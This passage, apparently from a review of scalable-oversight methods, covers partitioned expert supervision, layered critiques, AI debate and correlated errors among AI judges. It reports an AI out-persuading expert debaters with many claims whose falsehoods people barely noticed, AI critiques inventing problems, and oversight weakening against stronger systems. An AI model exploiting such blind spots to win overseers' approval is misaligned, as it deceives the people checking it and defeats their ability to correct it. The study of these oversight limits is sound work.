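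Specialists can contribute even when none of them knows the full answer. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, consider multiple-choice questions in which each option belongs to a different field. For each question, they pick a specialist at random and ask only whether the answer is the option from that person's field. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing the right diagnosis.

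If there are K options and the AI avoids the ruled-out one in a share q of such cases, an unbiased estimate of the AI's accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

With four options and q at 90%, the AI's accuracy is 70%. Rejections carry less information than full answers, so the same precision takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many, which is 3.9 times here. Rejections therefore save time only if each takes less than about a quarter as long as a full answer. With four options, the formula also turns an error of one percentage point in q into an error of three points in the estimated accuracy.

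### When the overseer can do neither reliably

People may be able to judge a critique of an answer when they cannot judge the answer itself. Wen and colleagues had participants answer questions from five exams, critique pairs of other people's answers, and then critique pairs of critiques. Accuracy rose by 12 to 24 percentage points from the first stage to the third, which took 10 to 16 minutes per question.

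Much of this gain came from using more people's work, because each person in the third stage could draw on two answers and two critiques. A majority vote among five people who answered the question on their own takes about the same total effort, and the advantage over that vote was 1.6 to 8.8 points. When the larger AI model wrote the answers and critiques for the hard English exam, human accuracy was 67% at the first level of critique, 64% at the second and 72% at the third. In mathematics, it was 69%, 70% and 66%, so further levels brought no steady improvement.

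Another approach is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on little-known scientific and technological developments. People chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate with three short turns per side, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single AI adviser argued for one answer instead, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

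Debate helped people correct false beliefs, but their accuracy was only 57.6%, which is poor for a choice between two statements. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that size, this result is not reliably better than chance. If both kinds of error are equally likely, an answer with this accuracy provides only 0.017 bits of information. Results were more encouraging in a version with several judges, where weighted voting raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

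Other results are mixed. Jain and colleagues showed some raters two opposing AI arguments about each sentence, but the arguments did not make them more accurate. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the AIs sometimes invented problems. It also cites research on four oversight games, including debate, in which oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

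An overseer in this position should use debates or critiques only after they have improved accuracy on similar items with known answers. If they have not, collecting more opinions is probably a waste of time. The overseer would do better to look for a part of the task that somebody can check, or for a test that does not depend on opinion, such as running a program.

### Easy questions and persuasive answers

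A procedure that rewards consistent answers may steer overseers away from the distinctions that matter. Bıyık and colleagues had good reason to prefer questions that people using robots could answer easily, but people can find a question easy because they notice only something superficial.

Suppose an overseer can pick the politer of two answers 98% of the time, but the one with the sounder proof only 65% of the time. If the two answers are equally likely to be better in each respect, a judgment of politeness yields 0.86 bits and a judgment of soundness yields 0.07 bits. A program that chooses questions only by how many bits they yield will choose the one about politeness. But if soundness is the unknown that matters, only the question about soundness is useful, even though it is harder for the overseer to answer.

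Confident answers can also be wrong. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain discussed political issues by text with an AI system or a human. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had prepared and could win cash prizes.

The AI's persuasive advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than coached debaters. Across the conditions, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasion, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. People barely noticed falsehoods, as the share of false claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with their feeling that the other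 side had made things up.

These people were discussing policy and had not been told to look for errors, so a trained overseer might do better. But the results suggest that an overseer who compares two answers may prefer the one with more claims, whether or not they are true. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, but this would not help an overseer who records a verdict straight after reading. Limiting the length of answers might help, but shorter answers may also leave out evidence that overseers need, so the limit should be tested with overseers first.

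### Why more answers do not remove a shared error

Asking more people reduces noise only to the extent that they make different mistakes. In the earlier example, overseers picked the better answer 90% of the time when the flaw was visible and 30% of the time when it was hidden. If five of them vote independently, the majority picks the better answer 99% of the time when the flaw is visible, but accuracy on hidden flaws falls from 30% to 16%. With 25 people, it falls below 2%. If 70% of the flaws are visible, five votes raise overall accuracy only from 72% to 74%.

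The ratings that Jain and colleagues collected suggest that real people share errors too. If every sentence had been equally hard and the errors independent, a majority vote of five ratings with 75.1% accuracy would have been right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time.

For judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, a common formula gives the number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth:

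n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges would hardly help, because at that correlation even a very large panel is equivalent to at most 2.6 independent judges (1/0.39). All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

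Using different models as judges does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that unanimous agreement among ten AI judges is worth only about 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the model family, prompt or training seed does not remove the shared errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) also finds that mixing model families does not make errors independent. Stronger judges were less biased, but swapping the order of two answers still changed 12% to 15% of their verdicts, compared with 32% for the weakest judge.

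Shared errors also weaken systems that send only uncertain cases to people. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) studies a system that accepts an automated judge's confident verdicts and passes on the rest, but warns against relying on any automated judge alone for important decisions. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a panel of three language models gave the same wrong answer as the automated judge on 82 of 83 confident errors, so using the panel as a second opinion would have caught only one.

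Overseers should therefore check a random sample of confident verdicts as well as the uncertain ones. If one confident verdict in 20 is wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. A checker who reads the same polished answer may make the same mistake as the first judges, so the check should use evidence they did not have, such as the original document behind a quotation or the result of running the code.
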